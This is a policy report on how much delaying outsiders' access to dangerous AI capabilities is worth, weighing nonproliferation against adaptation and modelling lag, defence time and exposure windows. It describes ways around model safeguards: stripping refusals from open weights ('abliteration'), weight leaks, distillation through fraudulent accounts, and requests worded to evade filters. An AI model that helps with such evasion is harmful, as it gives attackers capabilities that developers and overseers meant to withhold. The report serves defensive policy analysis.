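# What It Is Worth to Delay Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

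## Delaying access and denying access

Developers train the most capable AI models, known as *frontier* models, in large computing centres at a cost few organisations can meet, so only a handful of companies have them at any given time. Some of these models' capabilities are dangerous if misused. A model that helps a biologist plan experiments may also help someone grow a pathogen, and a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for an intruder. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that frontier developers and the risk teams of government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now consider a major cyber, biological or chemical attack aided by AI a credible concern.

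To control access to AI, companies keep models on their own servers and vet the customers who want the riskier capabilities, and the US government restricts exports of advanced chips. These controls tend to delay *outsiders* (everyone a control is meant to keep out) by months or years, and rarely keep a capability from them permanently. People who agree about the danger still disagree about whether to aim for delay or for something more permanent.

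### How a capability reaches outsiders

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model, while others publish it as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, a practice known as abliteration. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

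Hackers can also steal weights, and staff can leak them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

An outsider who cannot get a model's weights may still copy from its outputs through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence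 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that the practice significantly shortens development times. They also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied for its R1 and V3 models, which doesn't fit the timeline, because R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. China has rejected the allegations, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

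Companies can make distillation much harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. With the same effort, a distiller would then need ten to a hundred times as long to gather the same amount. By the company's own figures, that is a serious obstacle, but distillers have other sources of data. Tom's Hardware describes foreign developers buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

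People who can train an equivalent model themselves don't need to copy one, and training one gets cheaper every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

A customer can misuse a paid service without a second model, by hiding the purpose of a request or wording it so that the safeguards fail. According to CBS News, it emerged in September 2026 that some users had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. Someone who gets past the safeguards in this way has the capability as soon as the service launches. But the developer can monitor use on its own servers and close accounts, which it cannot do when someone runs a copy of the model on their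 own computer.

Access through one route can also open another. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu extracted hacking capabilities from American models to build GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, The Tribune reported in *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If that is right, anyone can now download the capabilities Zhipu copied. A control on one route therefore delays access only until the next-fastest route opens. If a rival can train an equivalent model in nine months and will publish it, guarding the original weights perfectly for ten years delays access by only nine months.

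### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to do more than delay access. They model their proposal on the effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. They argue that powerful states can deter one another, but terrorists and small rogue regimes are less predictable, so states must limit what such actors can do. Their proposal for doing this has three pillars.

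*Compute security* means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would apply for licences that identify the chips and the buyer, owners would report resales and moves, and inspectors would check that the chips were still in place. Chips could also carry software that estimates their location and shuts them down if they are in the wrong country. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because they believe computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its results on standard tests.

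*Information security* protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. The authors want security that can stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. They consider it implausible to secure models against a superpower's spies, because doing so could take years of extreme focus and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, because published weights remain available to everyone, including terrorists. They therefore suggest an international red line against releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

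*AI security* covers the models that companies offer to the public. It includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities so that a working virologist gets help that an anonymous new user does not.

The modest bar for information security does not match the strategy's overall ambition. If a rival superpower can steal or develop frontier capabilities, keeping them from terrorists depends on that state choosing not to publish them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did on dangerous materials. That has yet to happen, at least on open weights. China has embraced them, and Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks.

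### Toner's reply

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, responded in 2025 with *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of the premises, agreeing that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict, lasting denial of access can manage the risk.

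Her argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. A policy with a *frontier target* applies to whoever has the best models at the time. Building those models takes ever more computing power, so the organisations that can do it remain few and easy to spot. A *fixed-capability target* is a specific ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage or hack the power grid. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist doesn't need the best model in the world if an older one is good enough.

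Any fixed capability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she gave the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition system that was very hard to build in 2012 and is trivial to reproduce now.

A policy of denying access then has to cover more people each year. Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not. Governments would have to monitor ordinary computer owners, and determined attackers would still get access.

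This bears on the compute pillar. The correlation that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite shows that models with more computing power do better. It does not show that the computing power needed for a particular skill stays constant, and Toner's argument depends on that amount falling. Both can be true, so chip controls might keep outsiders away from the frontier for a long time and still fail to stop them from getting the capabilities that frontier models had three years earlier. Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands.

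Toner instead proposes using the time between when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when that capability becomes widely available. She calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. During it, governments and companies could help operators of power and water systems rework their security, build new AI capabilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as a sketch and notes that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Society can lengthen the buffer by using limited controls to delay wide availability and better forecasting to start preparing earlier. She judges that the buffer had already begun in 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens.

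On the podcast, host Rob Wiblin raised the objection that adaptation may be too hard, above all in biology. If amateurs could start pandemics and nobody could afford to contain them, preventing access would be the only option. Toner replied that the capabilities would spread anyway, however appealing nonproliferation might be. She added that people overstate how inevitable severe misuse is, because intelligence agencies, checks on materials and refusals by models each stop some attackers. This is a good argument against trying to deny access permanently, but it does not show that the defences will be ready, and she does not claim that it does. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances." A new technique might also make models that are already public much better at hacking,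 which would end the buffer without warning.

Much of the disagreement over nonproliferation disappears if the word means delay. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to hold back open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time to adapt. She writes that this is not so different from her own view, and she favours the current lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents. She reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as meaning indefinite prevention. The remaining dispute with them is about how far surveillance should go once a capability has become cheap, and whether money and attention should go mainly to restricting access to models or to preparing for their spread.

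Some people doubt that restrictions delay attackers even briefly. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers already have capable open-weight models, only months behind the closed ones, and are unlikely to use services that companies monitor. If so, restricting frontier models would mostly hinder defenders, who could have used them to find and repair flaws first. This objection has force against controls that shut out both attackers and defenders, but much less against a release that admits defenders early, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. According to *Monday AI Radar 21*, that project gives key companies a head start in cybersecurity.

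Bernardi and colleagues' framework covers both kinds of measure. They trace a harm from the development of a capability through its diffusion, its use and the initial harm to the final impact. "Capability-modifying" measures act on development and diffusion. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts later, through *avoidance*, *defence* or *remedy*. To counter AI-written emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence) and plant misleading documents among its files so that a theft does less damage (remedy). Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work, and Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. They recommend releasing frontier models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

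### Lag, defence time and exposure

Suppose a workshop builds a cheap device that opens the most common front-door lock in a town. Other tinkerers are close to building one too, and burglars would have the device in six months if nobody interfered. The workshop keeps its plans secret and shops stop selling an essential part, so the burglars get the device after twelve months instead.

The *lag*, L, is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and outsiders' having it, here twelve months. The *added lag* is the part of L that exists because of a control and would vanish without it, here six months. The town's locksmiths, meanwhile, need eighteen months from the device's first appearance to replace every lock. That is the *defence time*, D: the time from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until society is safe against its misuse. The *exposure window* is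 the time during which outsiders have the capability and the defences are not ready:

exposure window = D − L, or zero if L is longer than D.

In the town it lasts six months. Without the controls it would have lasted twelve.

The same controls can achieve more or less than this, depending on D. If the locksmiths need only five months, they finish before the burglars arrive even without controls, so the added lag prevents nothing. If nobody can design a better lock, the window never closes, but the town gains six months before the burglaries start. Secrecy may also hinder the locksmiths. If they need twenty-four months because they cannot examine the device, the exposure window is back to twelve months, as long as it would be with no controls, which illustrates Saxe's complaint. Forecasting shortens D, because locksmiths who saw the device coming and started early have less left to do when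 it appears.

Counting months this way treats every month as equally dangerous, which may be wrong. Each version of the device might open a few more doors than the last, so that burglars with an old version could still get into some houses. Or every version might fail until someone perfects the final component, and then the device would open every door. AI capabilities could follow either pattern. How much is a lag of a given length worth, and does the answer depend on whether harm rises gradually with capability or jumps?

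## What a lag is worth when harm rises smoothly and when it jumps

The small model below helps show what a lag is worth in each case. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its round numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.

Let c(t) be the capability of the best frontier model in year t. Outsiders trail it by a lag of L years, so their capability is c(t − L). Let h(c) be the harm that outsiders with capability c would do in a year if nobody had built defences, measured in deaths, dollars or any other fixed unit. Harm is *smooth* if h rises a little with each gain in capability. It has a *sharp threshold* if h stays near zero up to some level of capability and then jumps to H.

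Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why outsiders might trail the frontier like this without ever catching up. Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, which they call the *access effect*. The advances that lower this cost also let the biggest spenders get more capability for their money, the *performance effect*, so those companies keep reaching new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues add that performance on a direct measure, such as predicting the next word, rises continuously, while the ability to do something useful in the world may appear abruptly. Harm could therefore rise smoothly or jump even if the frontier advances steadily.

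### A lag without defences

Suppose nobody ever builds defences, and start the clock before outsiders can do any damage. A lag makes everything happen L years later. By year T, outsiders have done only the harm that they would otherwise have done by year T − L, and the lag has averted the rest:

harm averted by year T = ∫ h(c(t)) dt, from t = T − L to t = T.

A six-month lag spares society the most recent six months of harm. If harm eventually levels off at H a year, the total averted by a lag of L years settles at L × H, however harm reached that level.

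Suppose H = 100 and harm can follow one of two paths. On the smooth path, yearly harm rises by 10 each year and levels off at 100 in year 10. On the other, there is no harm until year 5, when yearly harm jumps to 100. By year 4, a half-year lag has averted about 19 units of harm on the smooth path and none on the path with the jump. By year 6, the figures are about 29 and 50. From the middle of year 11, both are 50. The shape affects when the benefit arrives but not its final size, so shape alone can't decide what a lag is worth.

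### Adding defences

Now suppose society does build defences, and that every capability has the same defence time D.

With a sharp threshold, there is one dangerous capability and one exposure window, so the total harm is H × max(0, D − L). If D is two years and H is 100 units a year, outsiders do 200 units of harm with no lag, 150 with a half-year lag and none with a two-year lag. A longer lag prevents no further harm, because the defences are already in place.

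With smooth harm, every small gain in capability has its own exposure window, and new ones keep opening as the frontier advances. At any moment outsiders have everything the frontier had L years ago, while society is safe against everything the frontier had D years ago. Between those two levels is a band of capabilities that outsiders can use and nobody can yet stop. If capability grows by g units a year, the band is g × (D − L) units wide. If each unit adds s to yearly harm, then

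yearly harm = s × g × max(0, D − L).

The band moves up as AI improves, but it never closes while L is shorter than D. Suppose s × g is 10, as on the smooth path above, and D is again two years. Yearly harm is 20 with no lag and 15 with a half-year lag, a quarter less. The lag therefore prevents 5 units of harm every year, whereas at the threshold it prevents 50 units once. After ten years the totals are equal, and from then on the lag has prevented more harm in the smooth case.

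The one-quarter reduction assumes that harm rises in a straight line. Suppose instead that harm doubles with each year of progress. The yearly harm is then h(c(t − L)) − h(c(t − D)), the harm from everything outsiders have minus the harm that defences block. With the same two-year D, a half-year lag cuts yearly harm by about 39%. The reduction is larger because a lag always withholds the newest capabilities, which in this case are the most harmful.

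### A single catastrophe

Harm that flows at a steady yearly rate is a reasonable picture of fraud or ransomware. It is a poor picture of an engineered pandemic, where one event could account for nearly all the damage. For that case, let λ be the rate at which outsiders who have the capability would cause a catastrophe. A λ of 0.1 a year means one every ten years on average, and a λ of 2 means one every six months. If the exposure window lasts D − L years, the chance of a catastrophe during it is

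1 − exp(−λ(D − L)).

With D at two years, the chances are:

| Lag (years) | λ = 0.1 a year | λ = 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are rare, each extra half-year of lag lowers the risk by four to five percentage points, so the benefit is roughly proportional to the length of the lag. When attackers are numerous or quick, the first half-year hardly changes the risk and the last one lowers it by 63 points. A short lag then gives almost no protection, because outsiders still have plenty of time to succeed, and only a lag close to D helps much.

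The first six months of lag cut the chance of millions of deaths by about 3 percentage points at the high attack rate, compared with 4 at the low one. Even the smaller cut is worth a good deal, so "nearly worthless" needs qualifying. The attack rate mainly changes how much a longer lag would add. A government willing to impose a six-month lag against eager attackers has a far better reason to impose a two-year one.

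The pattern also depends on the catastrophe happening only once. If attackers can strike repeatedly, the expected number of attacks is λ(D − L), and a half-year lag cuts it by a quarter at any attack rate.

Harm that rises smoothly can also include a single catastrophe, if its yearly chance depends on the width of the unprotected band. Suppose the chance is about 4% a year with no lag and 3% with a half-year lag. Over ten years, the lag lowers the risk from 33% to 26%. But because the band never closes, the catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually unless something else changes first. The lag increases the average wait from 25 years to 33.

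*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. *State risk* builds up with every month that a capability is in use, while *step risk* comes with each gain in capability, however fast developers make it. Slowing research adds state risk, because each level of capability lasts longer. It doesn't itself change step risk, but it gives safety researchers more time to reduce both. A very high λ resembles step risk, because the catastrophe follows almost as soon as outsiders cross the threshold. Unlike slowing the frontier, keeping outsiders behind doesn't add state risk, because it shortens the time for which they have a capability that nobody can yet defend against.

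### Uncertain, late and missing defences

Nobody knows D in advance. If defences take D years, a lag of L saves whichever is shorter, L or D, so the expected saving is the average of min(L, D) over the possible values of D. Suppose D is equally likely to be six months or three and a half years, which still averages two years. A one-year lag then saves nine months of exposure on average, compared with a full year if D were certain to be two. But extending the lag beyond two years still helps, because there is an even chance that the defences are still unfinished. Each extra month of lag saves one month times the probability that the defences are not ready by then.

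Uncertainty about D matters more when the harm is a single catastrophe. With λ at 2 and D certain to be two years, a half-year lag lowered the risk only from 98% to 95%. With the uncertain D just described, it lowers the risk from 82% to 50%, because in half the cases the defences are finished just as outsiders get the capability. So anyone who argues that a short lag is useless against eager attackers must be confident that the defences will be slow.

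Developers and governments may also notice a threshold late. If they take six months to realise that a frontier model has crossed it, defenders start six months late and D grows from two years to two and a half. With a one-year lag, the exposure window lasts eighteen months instead of twelve. If the developer published the weights in the meantime, the lag is zero and the window lasts the full two and a half years. Late notice matters less when harm rises smoothly, because people can see the damage growing and have missed only a small part of it. Forecasting lets defenders start earlier, which shortens D.

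For some capabilities, adequate defences may never come. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model would not be enough to defend against a weaker one. In that case, a lag at a threshold only postpones the harm. Economists *discount* later harms, counting them for slightly less with each year of delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, postponing an endless stream of harm by eighteen months removes about 7% of its present value, and at 1% it removes only 1.5%.

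This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a lag averts L × H by any given date. Eighteen months without the harm benefit the people alive at the time, but if the harm goes on for a century, the lag averts only a small part of the total. Rob Wiblin's worry about adaptation in biology is strongest here, because a delay does little good if nobody can use the time to adapt.

### What delay costs

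Delaying access to a capability also delays its legitimate uses. Suppose legitimate users lose b for each year of lag, measured in the same units as harm. At a threshold with a steady flow of harm, each year of lag up to D prevents H of harm but loses b of benefit. If H is larger than b, the best policy is to wait until the defences are ready and then release, because any further lag deprives legitimate users without preventing more harm.

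The same calculation gives a stranger answer for a single catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do K units of harm, the expected loss is

K × (1 − exp(−λ(D − L))) + b × L.

Each month of lag averts more risk than the month before it, so the expected loss is always lowest with either no lag or a lag of exactly D. If K is 100, b is 10, λ is 2 and D is two years, the expected loss is about 98 with no lag, 100 with six months, 78 with eighteen months and 20 with two years. A six-month lag is worse than none because the lost use outweighs the averted risk. The best lag is only certain to be zero or D if D is known. If the defences might be ready early, an intermediate lag can be best.

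When harm rises smoothly, a lag prevents some harm every year, but users also lose some benefit every year. Users kept half a year behind the frontier go without the value of the newest capabilities for as long as the control lasts. The lag's worth therefore depends on how much harm the newest capabilities would do each year compared with how much good. Companies can reduce the loss to users by selling access to a model while guarding its weights, because most customers then get the benefits on time.

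The size of the window depends only on the difference between D and L, so shortening D by a month does as much good as lengthening L by a month, without making anyone wait longer. Gan's calculations for loss of control give a similar result. In a scenario where AI development at full speed ends in catastrophe with 75% probability, a developer moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most heavily in the early months. The customers lose services worth about two months of their average use, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research was less than one percentage point better. In this scenario, slowing research delays both better models for customers and the return of computing power that researchers no longer need once development is complete. The probabilities are the scenario's assumptions, so the result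 illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it.

A known threshold also limits when these burdens apply. Governments can leave weaker models alone, impose controls when a model reaches the threshold and lift them when the defences are ready. When harm rises smoothly, governments have no natural point at which to start or stop controls. Each generation of models brings new capabilities that society can't yet defend against, so the case for controls applies to all of them.

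A threshold can be set even when harm rises smoothly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting thresholds for misuse by expected harm. Its method breaks a risk such as cybercrime into typical scenarios, separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, and then uses test scores and other indicators to estimate the expected harm from a model released in a given way. The threshold marks the point where harm becomes unacceptable, so it has to move when defences improve. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) goes further and calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but "an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may need different policies if attackers can easily get an equivalent of only one of them.

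### Assumptions about attackers and the lag

In the model, outsiders act as soon as they have a capability. In practice they may need time to prepare, which has the same effect as a longer lag. If D is two years, L is one year and an attack takes six months to organise, the dangerous part of the window is six months instead of a year.

The model also assumes that L stays the same over time. Pilz and colleagues give reasons it could grow or shrink. The leading developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap, but smaller developers can catch up where performance is close to a ceiling. The model also leaves out misuse by customers and staff who have access from the first day, which no lag on outsiders prevents.

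Commey separates outsiders into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who can steal or copy a capability, and opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. Suppose the sophisticated adversaries are three months behind the frontier and the opportunists are two years behind. If D is two years, the lag protects society completely from the opportunists but leaves it exposed to the sophisticated adversaries for twenty-one months. The lag's value then depends on which group would do more harm. Opportunists matter most if the fear is that AI will let many more people attempt an attack, but a lag that stops only opportunists does little against a hostile state.

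### When a control delays defenders too

So far we have assumed that the control doesn't affect D. But defenders may need the restricted model to do their work. If each month of added lag lengthens D by k months, it shortens the exposure window by only 1 − k months. When k is above one, the added lag makes the window longer. The town had this problem when its locksmiths couldn't examine the lock-opening device.

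Commey's model replaces the fixed values for D and L with random times at which attackers and defenders each get an adequate substitute for the withheld model. Each group has a constant but different chance of getting one each month. If attackers tend to find a substitute sooner than defenders, withholding the model gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders get. This doesn't make open release the better policy, because release also arms opportunists and can't be undone.

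One alternative is a *defender-first window*, in which chosen defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it later. This works only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ_S and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

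Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and even an endless one would do barely better, succeeding one time in nine. Under Commey's main assumptions, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. The best window then lasts 1.72 years and succeeds roughly 72% of the time. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

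Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey changed only the ranges of the assumptions, the share for controlled access varied from 8% to 32%. The paper lists six unmeasured quantities that the answer depends on, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

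*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at software. In its model, a developer chooses how long to give defenders sole access to a new AI model, and then defenders and attackers compete over newly found flaws in weekly rounds. Defenders need about nine weeks to find a flaw, write and test a repair, send it out and wait for users to install it. Attackers need less time because they only have to produce a working attack.

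Giving both sides the same better model doesn't help the defenders. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' losses hardly change. Both sides work faster, but users still take just as long to install patches. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers have its predecessor, the frequency falls to 0.26 and the defenders' losses fall by more than a quarter. Withholding the new model from everyone also leaves both sides with equal models, so defenders gain an advantage only if they get access before attackers do.

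Landolt and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each week of delay to find the best window. The best window is longer when the new model is a bigger advance on the last one, and shorter when the weekly penalty is larger. This fits the difference between harm that jumps and harm that rises smoothly, since crossing a threshold is a big advance and justifies a longer wait than a small improvement does. For Mythos Preview, they calculate a best window of 24 weeks.

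That number depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It applies when the two sides compete over two flaws, and it drops to 12 weeks when there is only one. The researchers chose how heavily to penalize delay, using a value from the range in which the decision isn't obvious. They took the two sides' abilities from estimates by a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.1. The conclusion that early access for defenders beats simultaneous release is more robust, and held in 80 to 95% of the runs in which they varied those ability estimates.

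D might also be shorter than it looks if defenders have an advantage. Toner mentions an argument that whoever has the frontier model can use it to defend against anything weaker, and she thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Where it holds, D is short whenever defenders can use the frontier model quickly, which is more plausible for repairing software than for making and distributing vaccines.

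### Delay as time to learn

Economists have studied another reason to wait, which is to find out whether a technology is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how good the new technology has become.

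Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first and the rest follow, usually at a faster pace as people grow more confident. Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where taxes tailored to each sector aren't practical, barring the most dangerous sectors from switching until the risk has fallen far enough can help.

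In this model, a technology that improves faster should generally be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large. Its disasters would be worse, and a short delay gives up little of its total benefit because most of that benefit lies far in the future. If the potential damage is small, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Under the example's formula, a year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming only from 20% to 19.2%, so society would learn almost nothing from a lag of a year or so.

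The example also assumes that people learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, which is doubtful for misuse by outsiders. If a control keeps terrorists away from a capability, a year without attacks may show only that the control worked, and is weak evidence of what they would do with access. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might itself teach people about the risks, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Gan notes in a survey of this research that models in which society learns from adoption generally favour faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

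*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. People learn *by doing*, as they scale a technology up, and *by waiting*, as time reveals effects that are slow to appear. Scaling up risks an irreversible mistake, and waiting postpones the benefits. A regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does and may not bear all of any harm it causes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. Under some technical conditions, among the policies with that guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

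*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which deals with learning through experiment, recommends a different rule: a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard quota on how much experimenting a company may do. A quota suits cases where harm jumps at a threshold and the regulator roughly knows where it is, because the company can go as fast as it likes up to a safe level and then stop. When harm rises smoothly, there is no such level, so a limit on pace makes more sense.

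Koh and Sanguanmoo's main result concerns learning, but they also show how to include defences. In that version, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but more slowly the further the company has scaled it up. Each new generation of AI may likewise be harder to defend against than the last. If so, D will grow, and a constant lag will protect society less each year. In the smooth example with a half-year lag, yearly harm rises from 15 to 25 if D grows from two years to three. Keeping it at 15 would take a lag of eighteen months.

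## Why misuse can jump at a threshold, and who draws the thresholds

Harm can jump even while AI improves steadily, because many harmful acts take a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a task has ten steps, and someone working with an AI model has an 80% chance of completing each one, regardless of the others. The chance of completing all ten, or *end-to-end success*, is 0.8^10, about 11%. If better models raise the chance for each step to 90%, end-to-end success rises to 35%. At 95% per step it reaches 60%, and at 99% it reaches 90%.

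The number of steps changes where the rise comes:

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 80% increases the chance of finishing the task by about 11 percentage points, and going from 80% to 99% adds another 80. With more steps, the rise comes later and is steeper. Someone who tested only the individual steps could see respectable scores for years while hardly anyone could finish the task.

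### Chains in economics and biology

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) used this arithmetic to help explain why workers in rich countries produce so much more than workers in poor ones. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, failed. In Kremer's model, a firm's expected output is proportional to the product of its workers' reliabilities, so a small gap in skill at every task becomes a large gap in output.

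Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Under that assumption, improving one step is worth more when the other steps are already reliable. Suppose AI raises the reliability of one step out of ten from 50% to 90%. End-to-end success rises by 5 percentage points for someone who manages each of the other nine steps with 80% reliability, and by 37 points for someone who manages them with 99% reliability. The same help can therefore matter much more to a strong attacker who lacked only that skill than to a weak one.

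Kremer also considers work that proceeds in stages, where people can spot a mistake before they waste more effort on a defective product. Attackers who notice that a step has failed may be able to repeat it. If each step works 80% of the time, allowing one repeat raises that to 96%, and the chance that all ten steps succeed rises from 11% to 66%. Repeats take time and materials and give the police more to find. Misuse still jumps when attackers can repeat steps, but it does so with a model that is less reliable at each step.

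Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled biological attacks as a chain of steps to find out whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot. In their model, an actor has to pass N independent steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing a step is low for weak actors, climbs quickly over a middle range of power and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. Power is very unequal, with many weak actors and a handful of strong ones.

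If an attack happens in this model, a powerful actor is probably behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls, according to *Who Should We Fear More*. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one capable group passes each step 95% of the time, and a thousand amateurs each pass 40% of the time. With ten steps, the group has a 60% chance of success, and the amateurs can expect about 0.1 successes between them. With five steps, the group's chance rises to 77%, but the amateurs can expect about ten successes.

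AI could shorten the chain by doing some steps entirely. Halving the number of steps multiplied the amateurs' expected successes by about a hundred but hardly changed the well-equipped group's. The danger from amateurs can therefore rise sharply at a threshold while the danger from well-equipped groups changes slowly.

### What makes the rise more gradual

The arithmetic so far assumes that AI improves every step. If AI leaves one step unchanged, that step's success rate caps the success rate of the whole chain. Suppose the tenth step succeeds only 5% of the time, with or without AI. Raising the other nine from 80% to 99% then lifts end-to-end success from 0.7% to 4.6%, and no further improvement in them can raise it above 5%. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what actors can do.

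Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks biology has such a step. He argues that one stage in developing a new agent capable of global catastrophe is far harder than all the others, and that neither modern biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. He concludes that only a deliberate and well-resourced programme could succeed, so governments should prioritise intelligence work to detect such programmes over controls on large numbers of people. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, although they also write in their abstract that powerful actors are the more likely perpetrators unless the chain is short.

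Montague offers a theoretical argument because good data on these capabilities don't exist. His argument also concerns new agents. He expects health authorities to respond much better to a known agent, because they would recognise it and already know how to treat it and limit its spread.

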